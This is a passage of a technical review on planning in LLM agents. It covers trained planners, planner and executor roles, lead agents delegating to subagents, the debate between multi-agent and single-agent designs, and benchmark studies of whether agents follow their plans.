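The planner in Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, writes its advice before the executor starts and chooses how detailed to make it. Their system, AdaPlan-H, produces a coarse plan and then up to two more detailed versions. For a science game in which the agent has to mix green paint, Tan and colleagues show how the detail grows:

| Level | Part of the plan |
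|---|---|
| 1 | Look around to find blue and yellow paint |
| 2 | Look around and find the cupboard with paint supplies; identify the blue and yellow paints |
| 3 | As level 2, with possible actions such as "examine blue paint" |

AdaPlan-H predicts from the request alone how much detail the executor will need, whereas ADaPT adds detail only after an executor has failed. Nobody had labelled tasks with the right level of detail, so the researchers found it by trial. For each training task, GPT-4o used a successful run to write five three-level plans. The researchers cut each plan off after one, two or three levels, which gave 15 versions. An executor, Llama 3.1 8B, tried the task several times with each version, and the researchers kept the one with the best average score, preferring fewer levels. They fine-tuned another copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the plans they kept, then trained it on pairs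 of plans in which one had a better level of detail or led to better results.

To test whether adapting the level mattered, they also trained planners that always wrote the same number of levels. These are the scores out of 100 with Llama 3.1 8B as executor:

| Levels of detail | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 25.7 | 23.9 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
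| Always 2 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| Always 3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| Chosen by the planner | 54.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.3 |

Choosing the level of detail worked best on ALFWorld, but on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, writing all three levels every time worked slightly better. Success rates therefore give mixed support for adapting the detail, but much stronger support for training the planner. On ALFWorld, plans from an untrained GPT-4o gave worse results than no plan in eight of ten combinations of executor and test set. With Qwen2.5 7B as executor, for example, the score on new games was 75.4 without a plan, 54.5 with GPT-4o's plan and 88.8 with AdaPlan-H's. On ScienceWorld, GPT-4o's plans usually helped, so the harm depends on the environment.

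### Rewarding a plan for the help it gives

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, also trained a planner that writes its plan once, before execution. Their system, EAGLET, adds the plan to the executor's instructions, and the executor then works in a ReAct loop.

The main idea is in the reward. A strong executor may succeed despite a poor plan, so rewarding the planner for every success would teach it little. Si and colleagues instead compared runs with and without the plan. They used two executors, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of the same model already trained on the tasks, so that the plans would suit both a weak and a strong executor. For each one, the reward is:

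*g* × 1.2^(*n* − *m*)

Here *g* is 1 if the plan raised the executor's score and 0 if not, *n* is the number of steps without the plan, and *m* is the number with it. A plan that turns a failure after 15 steps into a success after 12 gets a reward of 1.2³, or about 1.73. On ALFWorld, where a game is either won or lost, a plan therefore gets no reward if the executor would have won without it, even if the plan saves steps.

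Before this stage, the researchers trained the planner on plans that another model had derived from successful runs, much as in *Plan-and-Act*. They discarded any plan that made either executor worse. On ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor, the average score was 75.5 without plans, 79.5 with GPT-4.1's own plans and 84.0 with EAGLET's. EAGLET's planner has only 8 billion parameters, so training for the environment evidently mattered more than model size.

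### Which role needs the stronger model

*Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with three roles on websites. At every step, a memory manager looks up relevant past experience, the planner updates the plan and picks the current subgoal, and the actor chooses a click or other action. If a developer can use only one strong model, the results suggest making it the planner.

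They enlarged one role at a time, from a 3-billion-parameter model up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept the others fixed. They then fitted a line to the success rate *y* in percent for a model with *x* billion parameters:

*y* = *α* log(*x*) + *β*

The slope *α* was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. The same increase in size therefore had a third more effect in the planner than in the actor. That difference is real, but it hardly shows that the actor is unimportant. The exact slopes may also be unreliable, because enlarging all three roles at once gave a poor fit and a slope of only 15.6, less than for the planner alone.

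Wu and colleagues also trained one role at a time by reinforcement learning, with another model grading each complete run. All versions used the same 7-billion-parameter model for the planner:

| Site | Only the planner trained | Only the actor trained | Both trained, as one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Google Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Coursera | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
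| Allrecipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

Training only the planner was best on two sites, tied on one and came second on the other. The percentages imply only about 40 tasks per site, so the large gap on Amazon amounts to eight tasks. The researchers suspect that the shared model did badly because training for one role conflicted with training for the other. HiPER also trains one model for both roles but does well, possibly because it assigns credit to each level separately. In this experiment, every decision in a run got the same grade.

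Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, swapped the models in the two roles without training them. They built their benchmark mainly to study attacks on agents, but first measured how well the systems worked without any. It has 84 office and travel tasks, such as changing a rent payment or finding the time of an event in a calendar. After the executor has run a plan, the planner can look at the results and replan. The table shows the average share of tasks completed over five runs, for three pairs of models:

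| Models A and B | A in both roles | A plans, B executes | B plans, A executes | B in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 70.2% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 76.2% |

With the GPT-5 models, using the smaller model as the executor did not hurt performance, but using it as the planner lowered the score by more than 20 points. With the Gemini models, a weak planner did more harm than a weak executor, but the weak executor alone still lowered the score by 24 points. Apparently, an executor has to reach some minimum standard, and beyond that a better one adds little.

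Memory was also more important for the planner than for the executor. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-mini as executor, the system completed 69.5% of tasks when neither model kept a record of earlier steps, 86.6% when only the planner did and 85.2% when both did. This helps explain why a weak planner hurts performance so much. In both studies, the planner revises its plan as results come in, so it has many chances to misdirect the executor. The relative importance of planner and executor may be different when the planner runs only once, and analyses of failed web tasks attribute more of the failures to execution.

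### Whether strong models still need a trained planner

For most purposes, probably not, although a trained planner can still add a few points. The best evidence comes from Si and colleagues, who gave the same plans to executors of very different strength. MPO, in the third column, is an earlier trained planner that learned partly from plans edited by people. The scores are averages out of 100 over ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop:

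| Executor | No planner | With MPO | With EAGLET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 88.1 |

EAGLET's gain shrinks from 19.9 points with Llama to 3.6 with GPT-5, and MPO's almost disappears, partly because GPT-5 had less room to improve. EAGLET's gain falls less when measured as a share of the points each model was still missing, from 33% for Llama to 23% for GPT-5. So GPT-5 still benefited from the guidance of a much smaller model trained in the same environments.

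Turning on a model's reasoning can improve its score as much as adding a planner. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 52.3 with reasoning off and 75.3 with it on, a bigger gain than any executor got from EAGLET. But a reasoning model isn't necessarily a better planner for another model. In Dong and colleagues' tests, using the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the planner instead of the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 made almost no difference.

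The benefit of training also seems to shrink as small models improve. In Wu and colleagues' system, training the planner raised the average success rate from 27.4% to 35.1% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The newer Qwen3-VL 8B already reached 35.2% without this training, which raised its rate only to 35.8%.

None of these experiments used an executor stronger than GPT-5, and most were in text games and simulated shops, where a planner can learn the rules once and reuse them. A developer with thousands of similar tasks and a cheap executor has the most to gain from a trained planner. Lower cost may be a reason to train a planner even for a strong executor. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), a ReAct agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 30 tool calls per task, while agents that used the same model but could predict the results of actions beforehand made at most eight. EAGLET's plans reduced GPT-5's average from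 11.4 steps to 9.4.

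## Lead agents that delegate to subagents

Most of the trained systems in the previous section pair a planner with one executor, which carries out the whole plan. Companies have built research and coding products in which a *lead agent* instead keeps the plan and hands each subtask to a *subagent*, a separate model run with its own context window, which does the work and returns a short report. ReAcTree's agents worked in a similar way in simulated households. The products use subagents mainly to save space in the lead agent's context window. A subagent can read fifty web pages while the lead agent reads only the summary, although the lead agent then can't use anything the summary leaves out.

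### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) described an early Microsoft system of this kind. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal, which is ordinary software, runs them.

The Orchestrator keeps two written records. The first, the *task ledger*, sorts information about the request into established facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The Orchestrator then writes a plan that assigns an agent to each step. Listing guesses separately lets the model use information from its training without treating it as established. AutoGPT, which made up part of its weather report, had no separate entry for guesses.

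The second record, the *progress ledger*, consists of the answers to five questions, which the Orchestrator works through before every step:

- Is the request complete?
- Is the team going round in circles?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

A counter goes up by one whenever the second or third answer indicates a loop or a lack of progress. The work continues until the count reaches three. The Orchestrator then stops, considers what went wrong and what it has learned, updates the task ledger and writes a new plan. In the Lisbon example, three empty fare searches in a row would be enough to trigger a new plan.

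After each new plan, all the agents clear their contexts. This removes dead ends, but also any useful detail that the Orchestrator didn't record. The agents also lose information earlier, because each one passes on only its reflections on a tool's output, as *AgentX* (2025) describes, and not the rest of its context.

The program enforces the counter but not the plan. Fourney and colleagues call the plan a hint that agents don't have to follow exactly, so it is a plan in context.

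Magentic-One, with GPT-4o in every role, correctly answered 32.3% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and writing code. GPT-4 alone had scored 6.7%, and people score 92%. Using o1-preview for planning and coding raised the score to 38%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the best systems of October 2024.

To measure what the Orchestrator contributed, the researchers replaced it with a simple version that only picked the next agent. Performance fell by 31%. This removed the ledgers, plan, loop detection and written instructions all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the plan alone contributed. Removing any one of the worker agents reduced performance by 21% to 39%.

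Fourney and colleagues suspect that this complex setup helps on long tasks but creates more chances for error on short ones. Their results only partly support this. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, the GPT-4o version beat the best comparable system on hard questions (16.9 against 13.3) and lost to it on easy ones (69.9 against 81). But on GAIA, it was furthest behind, in relative terms, on the hardest level.

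### One request through Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature. A lead agent creates subagents as needed, typically three to five at a time, and each runs its own search loop.

Suppose a maker of hearing aids asks whether a chip shortage could delay next year's production, and mentions that it uses an old type of low-power chip. (The request and its numbers are invented, but the steps are Anthropic's.)

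1. **Planning.** The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context window. The system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens, and the plan has to survive that.
2. **Delegation.** The lead agent writes task descriptions for three subagents, one each for factory capacity, delivery times and export restrictions.
3. **Search.** Each subagent searches, judges what it finds and adjusts its next query. It reads 60,000 tokens along the way.
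4. **Summary.** Each subagent returns 1,000 tokens of findings.
5. **Synthesis.** The lead agent combines the findings. If something is missing, it creates more subagents, and otherwise it writes the report.
6. **Citation.** A separate agent goes through the report and the documents and adds a source to each claim.

The lead agent has read 3,000 tokens of findings instead of 180,000 tokens of web pages, which would nearly have filled its window. More than 98% of what the subagents read never reached the agent that wrote the report. Most of that was surely irrelevant, but some of it may have mattered:

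| Handover | What arrives | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request to task description | "Find current delivery times for chips" | The company needs an old low-power type |
| Web pages to summary | "Delivery takes 26 weeks" | The figure comes from one distributor's blog |
| Summaries to report | "Delivery takes 12 to 26 weeks" | The 12 weeks apply to memory chips |

The citation agent goes back to the documents and could catch the last two problems, but its job is to find a source for each claim, and both figures have one.

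The first kind of loss occurred in early versions of Anthropic's lead agent, which wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

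*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an example of the second kind, in a chain of agents that estimated probabilities. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

To address what it calls the "game of telephone," Anthropic lets subagents save their full work to files and send the lead agent a reference. This suits code, reports and charts, which lose a lot when summarized, but it only helps if the lead agent opens the file.

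The lead agent also has to judge how much work a request needs. Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt. A simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. In the June 2025 version, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that was pursuing the wrong thing, and one slow search could delay the whole process.

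Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. This gain is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. One task, which was easier to divide than most requests, was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

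Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

### Plans that a user approves

A bad plan does more damage when several agents act on it, and the user may be the only one who can tell that it is bad. *Magentic-UI* (2025) therefore added an approval step to an Orchestrator much like Magentic-One's. In planning mode, the user and the Orchestrator agree on a list of steps. In execution mode, the program keeps track of the current step and the Orchestrator assigns it to an agent. If the progress ledger shows that a new plan is needed, the system returns to planning mode, and the user must approve the new plan. The hearing-aid maker could point out at this step that the plan doesn't mention the type of chip.

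Coding agents adopted a similar step in 2025. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can read the project and propose changes but can't edit files until the user accepts the plan. After that, the plan is again text in the model's context, and no program checks each edit against it.

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also introduced to-do lists, in which the model marks each item as pending, in progress or completed. Updating the list repeats the remaining steps near the end of the context, which should make them harder to overlook. The list also lets the user follow the progress. Unlike in BabyAGI, the model rather than the program decides what to do next. The model also decides when to mark an item as completed, so the mark doesn't guarantee that the work is done.

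*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, keeps its task list outside the agents' conversations. Each entry has an ID, a task, an owner and a status, and software checks that every pending task has an owner. This makes it harder for a vague progress report to hide a gap. An entry with every field filled in can still be wrong if the owner mistakes a faulty proof for a finished one.

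### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Walden Yan published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the two principles behind his argument. The first is that agents should share the full record of their work, not just individual messages. The second is that every action carries implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

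His example, which *Cognition / Devin* also recounts, is building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario. Another builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the one in the game. The lead agent then has to combine two parts that don't match. Giving both subagents the original request wouldn't be enough, because neither can see what the other has chosen. Checking each part separately might not help either, since each may be fine by itself.

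The Lisbon trip has the same problem if one subagent books the flight and another the room. Both have the €700 budget in their instructions. The first pays €400 for a convenient flight, and the second pays €320 for two nights in a good hotel. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they cost €720, not including food. The lead agent could have divided the budget in advance, but it would have needed the prices to do that well.

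Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in one continuous line. For long tasks, another model compresses the history, as Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* explains. Tim Kellogg replied in *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), a Bluesky thread, that a system with a compression model is already a multi-agent system. He has a point, and a compressed history loses details just as a subagent's summary does. But a single agent can at least take account of its earlier decisions when making each new one, while two subagents working at the same time can't take account of each other's.

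LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that Yan and Anthropic largely agree, because tasks that mainly involve reading are easier to divide than tasks that involve writing. If two subagents return conflicting delivery times, the lead agent can compare them or order another search, but if they write conflicting code, the program may not run. Anthropic had also conceded that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel.

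### What Cognition changed in 2026

Cognition has since started selling a restricted form of what Yan advised against. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced in March that a main Devin can split up a large task and delegate the pieces. Each managed Devin works on its own virtual machine and tests its changes before it reports back. The main Devin can send corrections during the work and stop a run that is going wrong, whereas Anthropic's 2025 lead agent had to wait for its subagents to finish. It can also read the complete record of each run, so it isn't limited to summaries.

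Yan explained the change in April. According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), his new rule is that only one agent at a time should write, while others give advice. The managed Devins don't strictly follow this rule, because they write in parallel. Cognition suggests using them for jobs with largely independent parts, such as replacing an icon library one section of the code at a time.

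The new setup includes a reviewer that shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. It is given only the changes and has to work out the rest from the code. Cognition reports that it finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, and that 58% of them are severe. Reviewing without shared context appears to contradict Yan's first principle. He argues that models make worse decisions as their context gets longer, and that a reviewer without the original instructions can question those as well as the code. The coding agent then uses its fuller context on the request to discard objections that don't apply.

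Cognition also let a small, fast model do the main work and call a stronger one for help. The first version was disappointing because the small model was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. That fits the tests of planner and executor roles in the previous section, where a weak planner usually did more harm than a weak executor.

One problem from the Flappy Bird example is still unsolved. ZenML reports that when a managed agent discovers something that should change what the others are doing, Cognition has no fully satisfactory way to tell them.

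### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and observed that such systems often performed barely better than a single agent. Six experts annotated the runs, and the researchers sorted the problems into 14 types. In an early version of the paper, 42% of the failures came from the specification of the task or the system, 37% from poor coordination between agents, and 21% from missing or faulty checks of the result. The dataset later grew to 1,642 runs, labelled by a language model.

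These figures support Yan's objection less than they seem to. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists repeated steps, a familiar problem of single ReAct loops, in the first group. The second includes a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which doesn't require a second agent either. Other types of failure, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input, do concern coordination, but the 37% isn't the share of failures that a single agent would have avoided.

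Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), also argued that better models wouldn't be enough, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad. They may be right, but a collection of failed runs by teams of agents can't show whether the structure was to blame. Testing that requires giving the same tasks to a single agent.

### One agent against several

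Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- *centralised*, with a lead agent that directs the others;
- *decentralised*, in which the agents discuss the task among themselves;
- *hybrid*, with a lead agent and some direct discussion;
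- *independent*, in which the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together.

All had the same tools and prompts. The researchers also matched the total number of steps, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team. These are the average success rates for the single agent and the team with a lead agent:

| Task | Single agent | Lead agent and subagents | Relative change |
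|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

At one extreme, in financial analysis, one subagent could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could study the effect on operations, all without needing each other's results. At the other extreme, in the crafting task, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. When a lead agent ran the same task, it gave the recipe to one subagent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used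 up steps that the task needed.

The small differences in the middle of the table mean little because the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb. Extra agents tend to hurt when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of more agents is proportional to:

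0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

Here *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of 45%. The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but the exact threshold isn't. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so with the second number held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The office tasks are one exception, with a single agent succeeding 62.9% of the time and a decentralised team 66.4%.

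The study reported an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate, from the records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams succeeded 37.0% of the time on average and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification had no significant effect on success once the regression accounted for other factors such as efficiency.

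*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that the effect of adding agents depends on the task. On college computer science questions, adding agents lowered accuracy from the 56.9% that one agent achieved.

### Better plans, more tokens or more room

A lead agent with subagents differs from a single agent in at least three ways. It divides the work explicitly, usually uses more tokens, and spreads the material over several context windows.

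Anthropic attributes much of its own gain to the second, writing in its post that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This correlation doesn't prove that a larger budget would have made the failed runs succeed. But the web research row in the table also suggests that budget matters. When Kim and colleagues gave the single agent as many steps as the whole team, the team lost its advantage. The two tests used different questions and models, and Anthropic's internal test may have contained more requests that were easy to divide.

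In financial analysis, extra steps don't fully explain the advantage of the team with a lead agent, because it won even with the number of steps matched. Independent teams, which had no lead agent, scored about 55%, or 57% higher than a single agent. Roughly 20 of the 28 points gained therefore came from using several agents, and the other eight came from adding the lead agent. (Joining all the answers together may have inflated the independent teams' score, since a longer answer is more likely to contain the right fact.) In web research, independent teams did 35% worse than a single agent, and adding a lead agent only brought the result back to the single agent's level.

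The effect of separate context windows is the hardest of the three to isolate. In *Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's post, the developer Simon Willison (2025) considers them the key benefit because a team of agents can process far more than 200,000 tokens. Models with larger windows need this less. Cognition's experience with its reviewer suggests that a fresh context can be useful well before the old one is full, but Cognition didn't publish a comparison with a reviewer that had the coding agent's history.

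Delegation makes most sense when a request involves a lot of reading and splits into independent parts that each produce a short result. A later Anthropic guide, as summarised by the blog gu-log, lists similar cases: keeping irrelevant material out of the main context, working in parallel, and using specialists. One agent is better for tasks in which every step changes the situation for the next.

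For the Lisbon trip, subagents could look up the fares, the room prices and the sights, while the lead agent chooses the dates and does all the booking. But one agent can make those three searches itself, using about a quarter of the tokens if Anthropic's averages apply. Subagents would become worthwhile if the traveller wanted to compare thirty cities.

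## Whether agents follow their plans, and where tasks fail

When a plan is only text in an agent's context, as in Magentic-One or Claude Code, the agent can buy the Lisbon ticket before comparing rooms even if the plan lists comparing rooms first. An enforced plan prevents this. Two studies from 2026 measured how closely agents follow plans in context, and one also tested the effect of enforcement. Other researchers gave models a correct plan and counted how many tasks still failed.

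### A score for following the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a model repair software in a ReAct loop. They ran it with four models, and 16,000 of the runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported to software projects. SWE-agent's standard prompt contains a plan with four phases:

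1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the test again and write further ones.

The researchers' software assigned each action to a phase and calculated three numbers for every run. *Coverage* is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. *Order* is the largest number of phases that first occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does something the plan doesn't include. The compliance score is their geometric mean:

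(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigate, patch, stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

Skipping a phase lowers the score twice, through coverage and order, but returning to an earlier phase doesn't lower it. The score also penalises useful steps that aren't in the plan, such as running the project's existing tests, which GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a small coding model, often did.

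| Model | Score, solved problems | Score, unsolved problems | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.90 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 38.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that compliance is generally higher when the agent solves the problem. The difference is small for every model, though statistically significant for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, and it is reversed for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were often on the problems it was least likely to solve. Compliance scores alone therefore can't show whether following the plan helps.

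### Changing the plan

Better evidence comes from the other seven settings, in which the researchers removed or altered the plan:

| Plan in the prompt | Effect on the number of problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, much lower for the DeepSeek models |
| No reproduction phase | Lower for all four, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| No validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
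| Existing tests added at the start and end | Little change for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, lower for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for a large drop with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderately lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four |

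The models whose performance dropped least without a plan were those that already worked much as the plan prescribed. Without it, Devstral-small still went through the four phases in order in most runs, presumably because of its training, whereas the DeepSeek models mostly navigated, patched and stopped.

Agents did worse overall with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Leaving out a phase may discourage agents from doing that step on their own. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. But part of the drop in performance had little to do with planning. After the researchers removed the reproduction phase, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 500 problems, and many runs ended early. Adding a harmless summary at the end caused the same failure on 413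 problems. Results from a model this sensitive to its prompt are weak evidence about which plans are good.

Following a sensible plan can also hurt. With a plan, each model failed 11 to 34 problems that it solved without one, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers ruled out chance differences between runs. In the cases they read, the model followed the plan and wrote a test to reproduce the issue, but the test was wrong, and the model kept changing the code without ever passing it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect the model may have seen some of these patches in its training data.

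Repeating the plan is the easiest improvement in the table to make, but it isn't clear why it works. Better compliance with the plan doesn't seem to explain it, because compliance rose by only 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. In DeepSeek-R1's unsolved runs, it fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Liu and colleagues think reminders stop the agent from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated folders. That could help without changing which phases occur.

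On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, compliance was 13% lower on average. The researchers used only the 31 problems that at least one of the models could solve. On these problems, the DeepSeek models mostly read files and edited code, and often did not reach validation.

### Enforcing the plan

SWE-agent's developers wrote the plan that Liu and colleagues tested. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the model writes its own plan for each task. The researchers compared three conditions, using the same model and the same available actions in each:

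- a ReAct loop without an explicit plan;
- the same loop with the model's plan in its prompt;
- a program that enforces the plan.

Besides the fixed, sequential (revised after every step) and hierarchical plans described earlier, they tested *search*, in which the model writes up to four competing plans, the program runs each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run. These are the success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three sets of runs:

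| Condition | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% | 5.8% |
| Loop with plan in context | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 3.8% |
| Enforced fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 4.8% |
| Enforced sequential plan | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 5.3% |
| Enforced hierarchical plan | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% |
| Enforced search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 5.7% |

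On ALFWorld, the household game, enforcing a sequential plan raised success from 48% to 63%. This is the closest comparison because, when DeepSeek-V4 chose for itself what to put in the prompt, it wrote a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 games in every set of runs, and hardly ever a hierarchical one. Enforcing other kinds of plan raised success to 84% or 92%, but the further gain came from the different kind of plan and the extra model calls it requires.

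The same comparison gives a much smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V4 mostly chose fixed and sequential plans there. Enforcing a fixed plan on every problem gave 37.2%, and enforcing a sequential one gave 39.5%, against 36.0% with the plan in context. On WebArena, the set of simulated websites, both kinds of enforced plan did worse than the plain loop, so enforcing a plan isn't enough when it suits the task badly.

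Models were also poor at choosing the right kind of plan. When DeepSeek-V4 chose and the program enforced its choice, it won 72.1% of the ALFWorld games, compared with 91.8% when it used search every time. Shuffling its choices randomly among the games would have given 74.5%. No model did reliably better than its own shuffled choices on any of the benchmarks. Worked examples of which plan suited which task usually helped, but turning on the model's reasoning did not consistently help.

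### How often the loop kept to its plan

To check whether an agent loop followed the plan in its context, the researchers wrote a *verifier*, a program that matches the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run counts as following the plan only if every step that can be matched appears in the right order. Extra actions are allowed. For example, if the plan is to take a mug from the countertop, wash it and put it in the coffee machine, the agent may look at two countertops first.

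The table gives the share of runs that kept to the plan, as a range over the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Much of the fall with length is expected because the test requires agents to follow every step, so they would fail more often on longer plans even if they followed each step just as reliably. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to a chance of about 81% for each step. At that rate, it would keep to about 26% of plans with six or seven steps and 15% of those with eight to ten. The actual figures were 31% and 10%. Length also helps explain why hierarchical plans did so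 badly in the loop, since on ALFWorld they had about twice as many steps as sequential ones.

Not every departure from a plan is a mistake. If the plan is to search the countertop and then the cabinet, and the mug is on the countertop, a sensible agent skips the cabinet, but the verifier would count that as breaking the plan.

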